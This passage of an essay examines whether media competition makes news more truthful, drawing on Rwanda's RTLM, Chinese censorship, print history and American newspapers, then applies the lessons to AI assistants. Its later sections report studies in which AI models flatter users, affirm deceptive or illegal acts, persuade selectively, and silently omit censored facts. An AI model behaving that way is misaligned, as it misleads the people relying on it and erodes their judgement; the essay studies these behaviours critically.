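The news did not spread far. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate's chance of correctly answering a quiz question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points. At that rate, a student with three roommates would pass a story to fewer than one of them on average, so the story would stop spreading unless many people read it directly. Students may also have told friends outside their rooms, but the data don't cover that. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship could survive even if far more students had free access but no encouragement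 to use it, while encouraging all of them would probably inform the whole student population.

David Yang draws the practical lesson in a summary by the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look."

### Entrants that made things worse

Rwanda had one national radio station, run by the government, until July 1993, when Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on the air. The private station was livelier and quickly became the most popular in the country. Listeners found its news credible and were suspicious of the government's station. Judged by its popularity and credibility, RTLM's entry looked like healthy competition.

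Members of Hutu Power, a coalition of extremists from the country's majority ethnic group, had founded RTLM. In April 1994 assassins shot down the president's plane, and extremists took over the government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM called for the killing and presented it as self-defence.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the station's contribution by comparing villages that had better or worse reception because of Rwanda's hills. Rwanda later prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised militia violence and 432,000 for other violence during the genocide. He estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 of these people, or 10 per cent, to take part.

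Much of the harm happened where people couldn't hear RTLM. Of the roughly 22,000 people whom its broadcasts drew into militia violence, about 16,000 joined because of reception in neighbouring villages and only 6,000 because of reception in their own. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that RTLM persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then went from village to village to recruit others. The contrast with the Chinese dormitories, where true information barely spread between roommates, is uncomfortable.

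The broadcasts worked through both false claims about Tutsi plots and an accurate message that the new government wanted people to join in the killing and would not punish them for it. Someone who already hoped to take a neighbour's property learned that it was safe to do so. Fact-checking could have rebutted the invented plots but would have confirmed that killers would go unpunished.

The estimate is based on radio signals and prosecutions, and critics have questioned whether a good signal reliably indicates that villagers listened. Prosecutions may also have missed many killers and included some innocent people. But reception of another station that did not broadcast such propaganda had no effect on violence, so the result is not just due to other differences between villages with good and poor reception. The exact figure deserves much less confidence than the conclusion that the station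 increased the killing.

RTLM had little effective opposition. Between 30 and 60 independent newspapers covered the whole political spectrum, but many people in the countryside could not read them. On the morning after the president's death, the government's station played classical music while RTLM gave the news. Yanagizawa-Drott also found suggestive evidence that the broadcasts had the most effect where fewer people were educated or literate. RTLM was on the same side as state radio, so it did not give listeners an opposing view. The president had been one of its strongest backers, and a founder who wrote some of its scripts had previously run the agency that regulated the media.

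An entrant can cause harm without intending to. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border media and nationalism*, studied Croatian villages near Serbia about a decade after Serbs and Croats had fought a war. Serbian public radio made its programmes for Serbs, but many Croats listened when they could pick it up, mostly for the non-political content, and heard Serbian nationalism as well. In villages with reception, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes and anti-Serb graffiti was more common. Hearing Serbian radio in a laboratory also made Croats more hostile towards Serbs.

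These listeners had more sources than their neighbours, including one from the other side of an old conflict, which many people would recommend as a cure for prejudice. DellaVigna and colleagues measured animosity rather than knowledge, so the villagers may have become more hostile while also becoming better informed, at least about what Serbian broadcasters were saying. A broadcaster trying to win these listeners over would presumably have spoken differently.

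### Why the results differ

The cases vary in what the broadcaster or publisher wanted, why people paid attention and who was in a position to reply.

| Source | Its aim | Why people used it | Who could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTV, Russia | To oppose the government party | A national channel with its own news | State television |
| Radio under Hitler | To win support for the Nazis | The established medium | Opponents had no airtime |
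| West German television | To inform and entertain West Germans | Mostly entertainment | East German television, which was less popular |
| Foreign news sites, China | To report the news | Hardly anyone did until encouraged | State media |
| RTLM, Rwanda | To incite violence | Lively and seemingly credible news | A distrusted state station and newspapers with few rural readers |
| Serbian radio in Croatia | To address Serbs | Mostly non-political programmes | Croatian media |

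When a broadcaster deliberately addressed the audience it reached, as NTV, the Nazis and RTLM did, people on average moved in the direction it wanted. The two stations that people overheard from across a border had unplanned effects. This is a serious reason to doubt that new sources help just by being new, because the most motivated entrants may have the worst aims.

Popularity did not track quality. The foreign newspapers offered Chinese students the most useful political information in the table but had the fewest willing readers, while nearly every East German home with a signal watched Western television for the entertainment. The ability to reply seems to matter most when the entrant is dangerous, though there is little evidence for this. No one can test what a strong rival station would have changed in 1994, and the six cases differ in too many ways to separate the effects of aims,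 audiences and opponents.

Comparing places with and without a signal also misses some effects of competition. If NTV forced state television to report more honestly, viewers all over Russia benefited, including those in the comparison group. News that spreads by word of mouth can reach that group too. The estimates may therefore understate the benefits of a good entrant. However, the large gaps researchers found between neighbouring areas count against Besley and Prat's assumption that everybody learns what one outlet reveals.

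### Pressure on assistant makers

That assumption matters a lot for AI. Several companies make popular assistants, and a government that wanted all of them to play down a scandal would have to deal with each one. By the original reasoning, each new competitor makes this more expensive. But an assistant tells one person at a time, rather than everyone at once as a newspaper does.

Suppose ten assistants have equal numbers of users, and nothing one assistant tells its users reaches another's users. Suppose too that users don't switch, because they don't know what they are missing. Silence is still worth 10 to the government in total, so each assistant's silence is worth 1. A company whose assistant tells its users the story earns only a tenth of the story's value, or 0.3, so the government can pay each company 0.3 and come out ahead. With a hundred assistants the figures are 0.1 and 0.03, so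 the number of competitors no longer affects whether buying silence is worthwhile.

Real assistants fall somewhere between this case and the newspapers. A journalist can put the same question to ten of them and publish the answers, which exposes any that stay silent and gives their users a reason to switch. This works well when an assistant flatly refuses to answer, but badly when it only shifts the emphasis slightly. Assistants also rely mostly on what reporters have already uncovered, so as long as the press is free, many of their users will learn of a scandal elsewhere. The danger is greater in a country where people have stopped reading the press, or where the government controls it too.

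Who owns the assistants probably matters as much as how many there are. Google also sells advertising, phones and cloud computing, which gives governments many ways to reward or punish it, much as FIAT's car business did in Italy. A company that makes only assistants has fewer such interests, though it may still want government contracts or need official approval. Besley and Prat's result about costly investigations suggests that a government would concentrate on the few most capable assistants and ignore the rest.

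A state can censor the media without bribing them. China's domestic news outlets censor themselves or follow orders from the Communist Party's propaganda department, because they would face heavy penalties for publishing the wrong thing. Chen and Yang quote the political scientist Margaret Roberts's observation that the government concentrates on "gatekeepers of information, rather than individuals". A company that offers an AI assistant to the Chinese public is such a gatekeeper. Adding more of these companies would do little to get a forbidden subject discussed, because the state can threaten four hundred firms with fines as easily as four.

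Censorship through an assistant may also be harder to notice than a blocked website. When the *New York Times* won't load in Beijing, the reader knows that something is missing, but an assistant asked about a sensitive event may give a fluent answer that leaves out the important part. If noticing the block is part of why people look for uncensored news, replacing blocked pages with such answers could reduce the already low demand for that news.

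### Models that no one can recall

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and that a model needs to run. Anyone with suitable hardware can then keep a copy. A government can still punish the developer or block the website that hosts the files. But in the example's terms, open weights create outlets that no one can buy, because the government can't bargain with everyone who already has a copy.

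Open weights don't guarantee that a model will provide suppressed information. A developer working under censorship may have trained it to avoid certain subjects, and every copy will start with the same gaps. People with the right skills and data can retrain a copy to fill them and publish the result. An organisation with RTLM's aims can also retrain a copy, and no company will be able to cut off its access.

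Most people will use whatever is easiest, which limits both the benefit and the danger. The students in Beijing had free tools, fast enough connections and a newspaper in their own language, but it still took four months of newsletters and quizzes to get many of them to read it. Finding, installing and running an uncensored model takes more effort than opening a web page, so it will matter to a typical user only if somebody turns it into a convenient service. Whoever runs that service becomes a new gatekeeper that a government can identify and threaten.

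## Whether new media become more truthful as they mature

RTLM had been on the air for only nine months when the killing began in Rwanda. A defender of the maturation claim could reply that this is too short for an audience to learn what to distrust, and that a fair test needs decades. Books and newspapers have existed for centuries, and their histories show what improved, how long it took and, less clearly, whether competition was the cause.

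### Printers, Protestants and witches

After Gutenberg introduced printing to Europe in the fifteenth century, book prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year for over a hundred years, according to a summary published by LSE. At that rate, a book costs less than a tenth as much after a century. Moving books between cities was expensive, so many printers had a local monopoly. When another printer set up in the same city, prices fell by 25 per cent.

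Printers who competed on price also had to offer different books, some of them radical. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) used the wording of titles to measure how Protestant or Catholic a city's religious books were. Protestant ideas spread most where several printers had been competing just before Martin Luther published his attack on the Catholic Church in 1517. Open-minded cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at what happened after printers died, and found the same pattern. These deaths are a useful test because, according to *New media, competition and growth*, when an owner died prematurely, his own firm shrank, but newcomers moved in and the city ended up with more competition.

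Competition therefore changed what people could read, but this doesn't show that it made books more accurate, since nobody can measure whether Luther's theology was truer than the pope's. Business manuals, which taught merchants arithmetic and accounting, come closer to a test. They became more widely available where their printers competed, and a merchant with a faulty manual would soon notice missing money. Similarly quick feedback helps people judge AI advisers.

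People got no such feedback on their beliefs about witches. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters. He told judges that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy and explained how to interrogate and convict them. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions by 1650. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

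In a sample of 553 Central European cities, the odds of a first witch trial were about 30 per cent higher when printers had produced nearly three editions in the previous decade, rather than the average of about one. Cities were also more likely to begin trials after their neighbours had. Popular fear of witches may have driven both the printing and the trials. But only five of the nine cities that printed the book held any trials, so printers weren't just meeting local demand.

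The timing of the witch hunts is evidence against the claim that new media become more truthful as they mature. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) notes that Christian authorities had for centuries refused to accept that witches existed. The worst of the hunts came between 1560 and 1630, when printing was more than a hundred years old.

Leeson and Russ argue that Catholic and Protestant officials competed for followers by prosecuting witches, which advertised their power to protect people from Satan. They expect this most where either church might win the population over. In their data on more than 43,000 defendants in 21 countries, trials were more intense where the two sides fought more battles. Spain, Italy and Portugal, where the Catholic Church kept its monopoly, largely avoided witch trials. The trials declined after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which fixed the religion of many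 territories and so removed much of the reason to compete. If this explanation is right, the falsehood receded because the churches stopped competing, rather than because competition exposed it as false.

The theory fits the data on individual cities less well. First trials were more common after decades with many religious battles, but less common in cities close to the fighting. Religious monopoly did not protect open argument either, since the Spanish Inquisition hunted Protestants instead of witches. Still, the witch trials are a good example of rivals sharing an error. The public already believed in witches, so neither church had much to gain by denying they existed.

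### England after licensing

England's press licensing law lapsed in 1695, half a century after Milton attacked licensing. Free Speech History's *1695* explains that the philosopher John Locke had lobbied against the law because he objected to the Stationers' Company, whose monopoly made books worse and more expensive, and not to argue for a free press. He thought people should be free to print whatever they were free to say, and answer for it afterwards if they broke the law. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay thought the lapse had done more for civilisation than Magna Carta, and Gardner's *Liberty, Licence and Leveson* describes how baffled Macaulay was that people at the time hardly noticed it.

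Newspaper printing in England grew from less than a million copies a year in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780, according to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*. But the new papers took sides. The historian Barker recounts that London's first daily, the *Daily Courant*, supported the Whigs, as did the *Flying Post*, while the *Post Boy* supported the Tories. England held ten general elections between 1695 and 1715, and the government set up its own propaganda operation. Parties had no national organisation in the modern sense, so newspapers helped give them an identity. The historian Black sees this as one reason politicians tried so hard to support, influence or control the press.

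A Londoner who bought both a Whig paper and a Tory one could check each against the other, and may well have been better informed than under licensing, though nobody has measured this. The record does show that competition arrived quickly without making the papers neutral.

### American newspapers leave their parties

The best evidence for the claim that new media become more truthful as they mature comes from the American press between 1870 and 1920. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, collected data on daily newspapers in 152 large cities. In 1870, 11 per cent of the papers called themselves independent, and the rest openly supported a party. By 1920, 62 per cent did, or 40 per cent excluding those that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat".

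Newspaper language also became less heated. Gentzkow and colleagues searched scanned newspapers, mostly from small towns, for emotive words and compared their frequency with that of the neutral word "January". "Slander" and its variants appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and about a thirtieth as often by the 1920s.

They also compared how newspapers covered two scandals fifty years apart. The Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal became public in September 1872 through a letter from a congressman, Oakes Ames. It listed politicians, including the vice president, to whom he had sold shares in a railway construction company. Of the eight newspapers in the sample that supported the Republican president, Ulysses Grant, four alluded to the letter that month but never reported that it existed. The other four reported it about two weeks late. Their articles used "lie" or a synonym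 1.6 times on average in the first two paragraphs, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers.

In April 1922 a financial newspaper reported that the interior secretary had leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome in Wyoming to an oil company. A court eventually found him guilty of taking a bribe. This time the newspapers used too few insults for Gentzkow and colleagues to compare. But Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks.

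So partisan papers used more civil language but still left out what hurt their side. A test of their language alone would have missed these omissions. Readers were better off mainly because fewer of them depended on such papers. In 1870, 78 per cent of the large cities with a daily paper had only partisan ones. By 1920, about 15 per cent did.

### When readers became worth more than a party

Newspapers in the 1880s had good reasons to stay loyal to a party. City councils paid newspapers to publish new laws, and councillors chose which papers. The working-paper version of *Newspapers and Parties*, Petrova (2009), reports that Brooklyn allowed up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) for four official party papers. Parties also gave loyal papers access to their private meetings and told members that subscribing was a duty.

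However, newspapers lost readers by staying loyal to a party. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, a newspaper has a true story that would hurt its party. Printing it would attract C extra readers, each of whom brings in advertising revenue a and costs c to supply with a copy. The newspaper prints the story if C × (a − c) is greater than the value of staying silent, which may be patronage or just the owner's satisfaction.

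Suppose a newspaper would gain $300 by not printing a story. The story would attract 10,000 extra readers, each of whom brings in 2 cents of advertising and costs 1.5 cents to supply. Printing the story earns $50, so the newspaper doesn't print it. If the cost of a copy falls to 0.3 cents, printing earns $170, which is still less than $300. If the city then grows and the story would attract 20,000 extra readers, printing earns $340, so the newspaper prints it.

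Changes like these happened. Paper makers switched from rags to wood pulp, and by 1910 the real price of newsprint had fallen to a fifth of its 1870 level. Daily circulation in the United States rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. Advertising's share of newspapers' income rose from about half in 1880 to 64 per cent in 1910.

Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, tested the role of advertising with data from the 1880s. Newspapers were more likely to be independent where advertising revenue was higher, and new papers in those places were more likely to start out independent. Because independence might itself attract advertisers, she also used local restrictions on billboards and handbills, which affected what newspapers could charge for advertising, and found similar results. Many of these restrictions followed a public outcry in 1873 over a patent medicine advertisement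 painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. The outcry had little to do with local demand for independent news.

Independent editors could print what they wanted, but they could still be biased. Independent weeklies had smaller circulations than partisan ones, so the pursuit of a mass audience probably explains independence among dailies better than among weeklies. Some independent weeklies may have served readers whom the party papers neglected, or had owners willing to earn less in order to speak freely.

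A medium can also become less truthful when its revenue falls. If advertisers in the example leave and each reader brings in only 1 cent, printing the story earns $140, so the newspaper takes the patron's $300 again. This can happen to old media too, including newspapers, which have lost much of their revenue. Growth does not always make a medium more truthful either. In the model, the value of silence is fixed, but a party may pay more to influence a larger audience, and Petrova notes that if readers hardly mind slant, higher advertising revenue can lead to more of it.

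Makers of AI assistants with millions of users have a reason to care about a broad audience similar to the one big-city daily newspapers had. Makers of campaign chatbots don't, because the candidate pays for the chatbots, as parties helped pay for newspapers in 1870, and satisfying more voters will not make a chatbot independent of the candidate.

### Was competition the cause?

In theory, competition strengthens the incentive to inform, because readers who would accept a bad newspaper over none can switch if it has a rival. But Gentzkow and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of competition from those of falling costs, growing cities and rising advertising revenue, because all of these changed together. They estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the rise in independent papers' share of circulation.

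Their own figures give some reason to doubt that the number of competitors was decisive. The last column shows a standard index of market concentration, averaged across cities. It is 10,000 when one newspaper has the whole market and 5,000 when two share it equally.

| Year | Big-city dailies | Independent | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 373 | 30% | 6,531 |
| 1890 | 476 | 35% | 6,410 |
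| 1900 | 486 | 34% | 6,215 |
| 1910 | 467 | 45% | 6,295 |
| 1920 | 421 | 62% | 5,833 |

The number of papers rose by 30 per cent between 1880 and 1900, while the independent share barely changed. Over the next twenty years the independent share nearly doubled, even though the number of papers fell by 13 per cent. Most of the gain between 1910 and 1920 came from party papers that became independent. Defenders of competition can point out that concentration also fell in that decade, so the surviving papers may have been more serious rivals. But the average city's market was still less competitive than one with two papers of equal size.

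Professional norms are another possible explanation. Newspapers rarely employed full-time reporters before the 1840s, but by the 1870s a big-city daily might have had two dozen. People who make a career of reporting have a reputation among their colleagues to protect. Some writers of the 1920s and 1930s, including Walter Lippmann, went further and described the move towards objective news as a natural stage for every press. Petrova has evidence against this strong form of the maturation claim, since a natural process shouldn't depend on where governments award printing contracts. County seats had fewer independent papers than other towns in the same county, although they were larger and had higher advertising rates, because county governments had printing contracts to hand out. New papers were also more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year.

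Libel law can punish false accusations, so it may have helped clean up the language. It can't have done much about the silence over Teapot Dome, because omitting a story isn't libel. Strict libel law can even make it safer to omit a story than to print a true accusation.

Scientific institutions matter for a different kind of truth. Dittmar finds that after printing spread, scientific activity grew particularly in cities where printing interacted with universities and political competition. Professors' pay also rose, most in the sciences. Universities had given science limited support before printing, so neither the press nor the universities seems to have been enough alone. Rival printers could sell both an anatomy textbook and a witch-hunting manual, and people with training and time were needed to establish which one was wrong.

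Schooling and audience learning are the hardest to assess. Literacy was rising and people were reading more newspapers, so they may have become better at spotting slant. They may also have wanted the same kind of news as before and been able to buy it for less money. None of these histories measured what readers believed.

### Judging by the survivors

Survivorship bias also makes maturation look more reliable than it is. Suppose ten countries adopt a new medium that misleads people badly at first. It slowly improves in six of them, but in the other four a faction uses it to seize power and shuts down its rivals. Someone who later studies only countries with a long-established free press will see just the six where the medium improved.

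Nazi Germany belongs to the second group, and its radio stopped broadcasting Nazi propaganda because the country lost a war. The same problem affects comparisons between media, since those that never earn trust tend to disappear and nobody writes about how they matured. Even when a medium does improve, looking at the average reader of 1920 leaves out the people it harmed earlier, such as the 45,000 executed for witchcraft before better books appeared.

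### Whether people are adapting to AI

If audiences are learning to be wary of persuasive AI, telling them to be wary should add little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of fifteen political topics with xAI's Grok 4.5 in the second. The AI argued against their initial view, or in a random direction if they were near the middle. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively.

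The warning, which was a few sentences long, reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 per cent. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no significant further difference. Such a large effect suggests that, as recently as September 2026, many people either didn't know that AI might be trying to persuade them or didn't think of it during the conversation.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 48 per cent figure comes from pooling percentage reductions across topics. Pooled in points, which weights the topics differently, the reduction was about 2 on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved by about 8 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The study had no group without a persuader, so some of those 8 points may just be people with strong opinions giving milder answers the second time. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the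 real persuasion than either figure.

Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that the warning didn't make people generally cynical, but it doesn't show that they still believe AI when it is right, because Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning on accurate or beneficial persuasion. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues' experiment with conspiracy believers. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference to how much it did, though the experiment could have missed even a halving of the effect.

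The effect of a warning depends heavily on whether it weakens true arguments as much as false ones. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Suppose a warning halves both effects. If three-quarters of the AI arguments people hear are for the wrong answer, the warning reduces the loss in accuracy from 8.3 points to 4.1. If only a quarter are, it reduces a gain of 5.4 points to 2.7. Such a warning could do harm on a reliable assistant. It makes sense on a campaign's chatbot, but a campaign has the least reason to display one.

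The researchers also delivered the warning just before the conversation, when people were most likely to remember it. They didn't test whether it still works a month later or after someone has seen it a hundred times.

American newspapers took about fifty years to go from mostly partisan to mostly independent. Much of that change had to wait for cheap paper and larger cities, so it doesn't show how fast people learn, and AI already has low costs and an enormous market. But newspaper readers had the advantage that papers stayed fairly stable. Someone who learned in 1872 that the *Albany Evening Journal* was a Republican paper could use that knowledge for years. By contrast, the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues compared came out seven months apart under the same name. The later one was more persuasive and markedly less accurate, so anyone who had carefully worked out how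 far to trust the first would have trusted the second too much.

The knowledge that any AI might have instructions to persuade goes out of date more slowly. The warning didn't name a model, and it reduced persuasion by models from two companies. It can keep people on guard as models change, but it can't help them decide which of two rival chatbots to believe.

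## When audiences reward agreement

Someone who can't tell which of two rival sources to believe may pick the one that agrees with them. If enough people choose this way, competition rewards *catering*, or shaping content to fit what the audience already believes. Two economic models of this demand-side bias differ on why it occurs and whether more competitors make it worse.

### Papers that sell agreement

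*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) sets out the standard model. In it, readers dislike slant, but they also dislike news that is far from what they believe. Beliefs and reports are points on a line, and each newspaper chooses its position on that line and its price.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Crime in a city has not changed, but every reader believes it has risen by 10 per cent. A reader's annoyance with a report is the square of its distance from the truth plus the square of its distance from the reader's belief. A report of no change scores 100, and so does a report of a 10 per cent rise. A report of a 5 per cent rise scores only 50 (25 + 25), so a paper prints that. A second paper would annoy readers more if it were more accurate, so it also prints 5 per cent. The two papers can then compete only on price, which makes the news cheaper but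 leaves it just as distorted.

Now suppose crime has not changed, but readers' beliefs about it are spread evenly between a 10 per cent fall and a 10 per cent rise. A single paper that wants to sell to everyone reports no change, because that is the middle of its readers' beliefs. If everyone buys exactly one of two rival papers, the papers report a fall of 7.5 per cent and a rise of 7.5 per cent respectively. Even the reader most convinced that crime has risen would have preferred a report of a 5 per cent rise. The papers go further than their readers want because the more their reports differ, the less they have to undercut each other, so both can charge more.

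| What readers believe about crime | One paper reports | Two rivals report | Average of the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: up 10% | Up 5% | Both up 5% | Up 5% |
| Evenly spread from down 10% to up 10% | No change | Down 7.5% and up 7.5% | No change |

When readers are divided, adding a second newspaper makes each reader's own newspaper less accurate. Only someone who reads both can get an unbiased picture, and only if the truth is in the middle. If crime had risen by 4 per cent, the newspapers would report a 5.5 per cent fall and a 9.5 per cent rise, which average to a 2 per cent rise. To recover the true figure, a reader would have to know how each newspaper slants its reports and correct for it. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that the diversity of readers matters more for accuracy than competition itself.

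The courtroom model, in which opposed persuaders reveal the truth by competing, also has two biased sources, but the judge has to listen to both, while these readers pay to hear only one.

There are historical examples of both rows of the table. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) quotes a 1938 account of newspaper editors in the American South who, as individuals, unanimously opposed mob violence, but whose editorials almost universally condoned lynching. They did so because their papers depended on readers' goodwill for revenue, so more papers with the same readers would hardly have helped.

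As an example of news for divided readers, Gentzkow and Shapiro compare three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The *New York Times* added that Iraqis disputed the number. Al Jazeera's website reported that commanders admitted they had no proof, and that the only bodies at the hospital were those of civilians. The reports were based on the same basic facts, and someone who read all three would have known which facts each had left out.

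The best evidence on what readers paid for comes from American newspapers in the early twentieth century. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) found that households preferred papers that shared their politics and that papers used their political positions to set themselves apart from rivals. In their estimated model, competition increased the range of views on offer, but the market still supplied less variety than would have been best. Residents of a town with two opposed papers could at least read both. The study concerns which party a paper supported, so it can't show how accurate the reporting was.

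### When agreement looks like accuracy

A household may buy a like-minded newspaper because it enjoys agreement or because it thinks that newspaper is better, and sales figures look the same either way. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) shows that newspapers can slant their coverage toward readers' beliefs even if readers want only the truth.

Their example is a newspaper that reports a successful cold fusion experiment. A reader who thinks cold fusion is very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the paper has poor information or poor judgement. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do, so a reader should trust a source less when it contradicts something they are fairly sure of.

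This gives a newspaper a reason to slant its reports, as an example with invented numbers shows. A reader thinks it 70 per cent likely that a tax cut raised employment. She thinks her newspaper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 75 per cent of the time). If both kinds of paper report honestly, an excellent one has a 70 per cent chance of reporting that the cut worked, and an ordinary one has a 60 per cent chance. A report that the cut worked therefore raises her confidence that the paper is excellent from 50 to 54 per cent, while a report that it didn't lowers her confidence to 43 per cent.

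Suppose the paper is ordinary, shares her starting view and has just found evidence that the cut failed. Given that evidence, it should put the chance of failure at 56 per cent. But it will look better if it reports success, so it has a reason to suppress the more probable answer. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this kind of bias can leave everyone worse off, including the papers.

People do seem to trust sources more when those sources agree with them. In one survey, nearly 30 per cent of conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15 per cent of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20 per cent of conservatives and over 35 per cent of liberals. In a 1979 experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results supported their own view. Psychologists often take this as proof that people like confirmation,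 but it is equally consistent with people honestly inferring that a study is more likely to be flawed if it contradicts what they believe.

### What feedback changes

The two explanations predict different reactions when readers see proof that their paper was wrong. The proof will bother them if they read for accuracy, but it needn't if they read for agreement.

Suppose the reader of the tax story eventually learns whether the cut worked. She then rates the chance that the paper is excellent at 57 per cent if its report was right and at zero if it was wrong, since an excellent paper never errs. An ordinary paper that honestly reports failure has a 56 per cent chance of being right, so its expected rating is about 32 per cent. If it reports success instead, its expected rating falls to 25 per cent, so it does better to be honest. Honesty remains the better choice only if she learns the truth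 in more than about 61 per cent of cases, and on most questions of tax policy she would learn it far less often.

Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts, sports predictions and stock returns, and more in coverage of a foreign war or the science of global warming. Consistent with this, the evidence they review shows that bias in weather reporting is fairly small and that local sports columnists don't excessively favour the home team when they forecast results. The columnists are a good test because their readers would presumably love to hear that their team will win. But if the team keeps losing, a columnist who keeps predicting wins soon loses credibility.

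A competitor's report can also supply feedback, so under this theory competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. Mullainathan and Shleifer instead expect competition to tie reports more closely to what each audience believes. Adding outlets may not reduce bias if one company owns them all. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that television news in more competitive markets treated George W. Bush and Al Gore more equally before the 2000 election. This is modest support for their theory, because competitive markets tend to be large cities, where audiences may be more politically mixed, and because equal treatment isn't the same as accuracy.

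Even readers who want the truth may not share a source. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, when readers start with different beliefs, each outlet can end up serving one group and slanting towards it, though feedback still reduces the slant. Rivals rarely see a chatbot's answers, so most feedback on those answers has to come from the user's own experience.

### How much agreement users want from AI

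Makers of AI assistants have good reason to find out what users like, and users like at least some flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceptive or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI also made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

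The preprint of the same study, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes one of these experiments. Eight hundred people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the other group did. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher (about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale). The two groups called their versions "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

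This is worrying, because a user who mistakes flattery for an outside opinion won't look for a second one. But the comparison exaggerates the commercial reward for flattery. The rival version was instructed to find the user at fault, so people may have been reacting to the blame rather than the lack of praise. People also only said they would come back, and fewer may actually do so.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave people a choice closer to the one a market offers. Five hundred participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely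 than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging AI more often called theirs the most objective.

Nearly half of the participants turned down the flatterer, which leaves room for a company that sells candour. But the people who most need an honest opinion may not be the ones who choose it.

Flattery can also help a persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* studied AI advisers that argued against participants' answers. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high when the AI's first message flattered the participant, after controlling for how the participant had opened the conversation. The study didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. Flattery also isn't essential, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8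 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

### Biased advice that still informs

A preference for agreeable assistants would matter less if their advice did little harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

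Even the ordinary chatbot took the user's side. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was leaning.

Without AI, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. But 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate.

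The likely reason is that 38 per cent of the considerations still opposed the participant's view. A person who had thought of none of them learned something, even from a chatbot that mostly agreed. Participants' views moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more opposing points, but the length of the conversation made no difference. Flattery did not seem to make criticism easier to accept.

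The version with extra sycophancy raised supporting points 77 per cent of the time and undid the benefit, leaving the gap about where it would have been without any AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and discount it, but don't notice when they get more than usual. People who rarely used AI benefited less from the ordinary chatbot, which fits this explanation.

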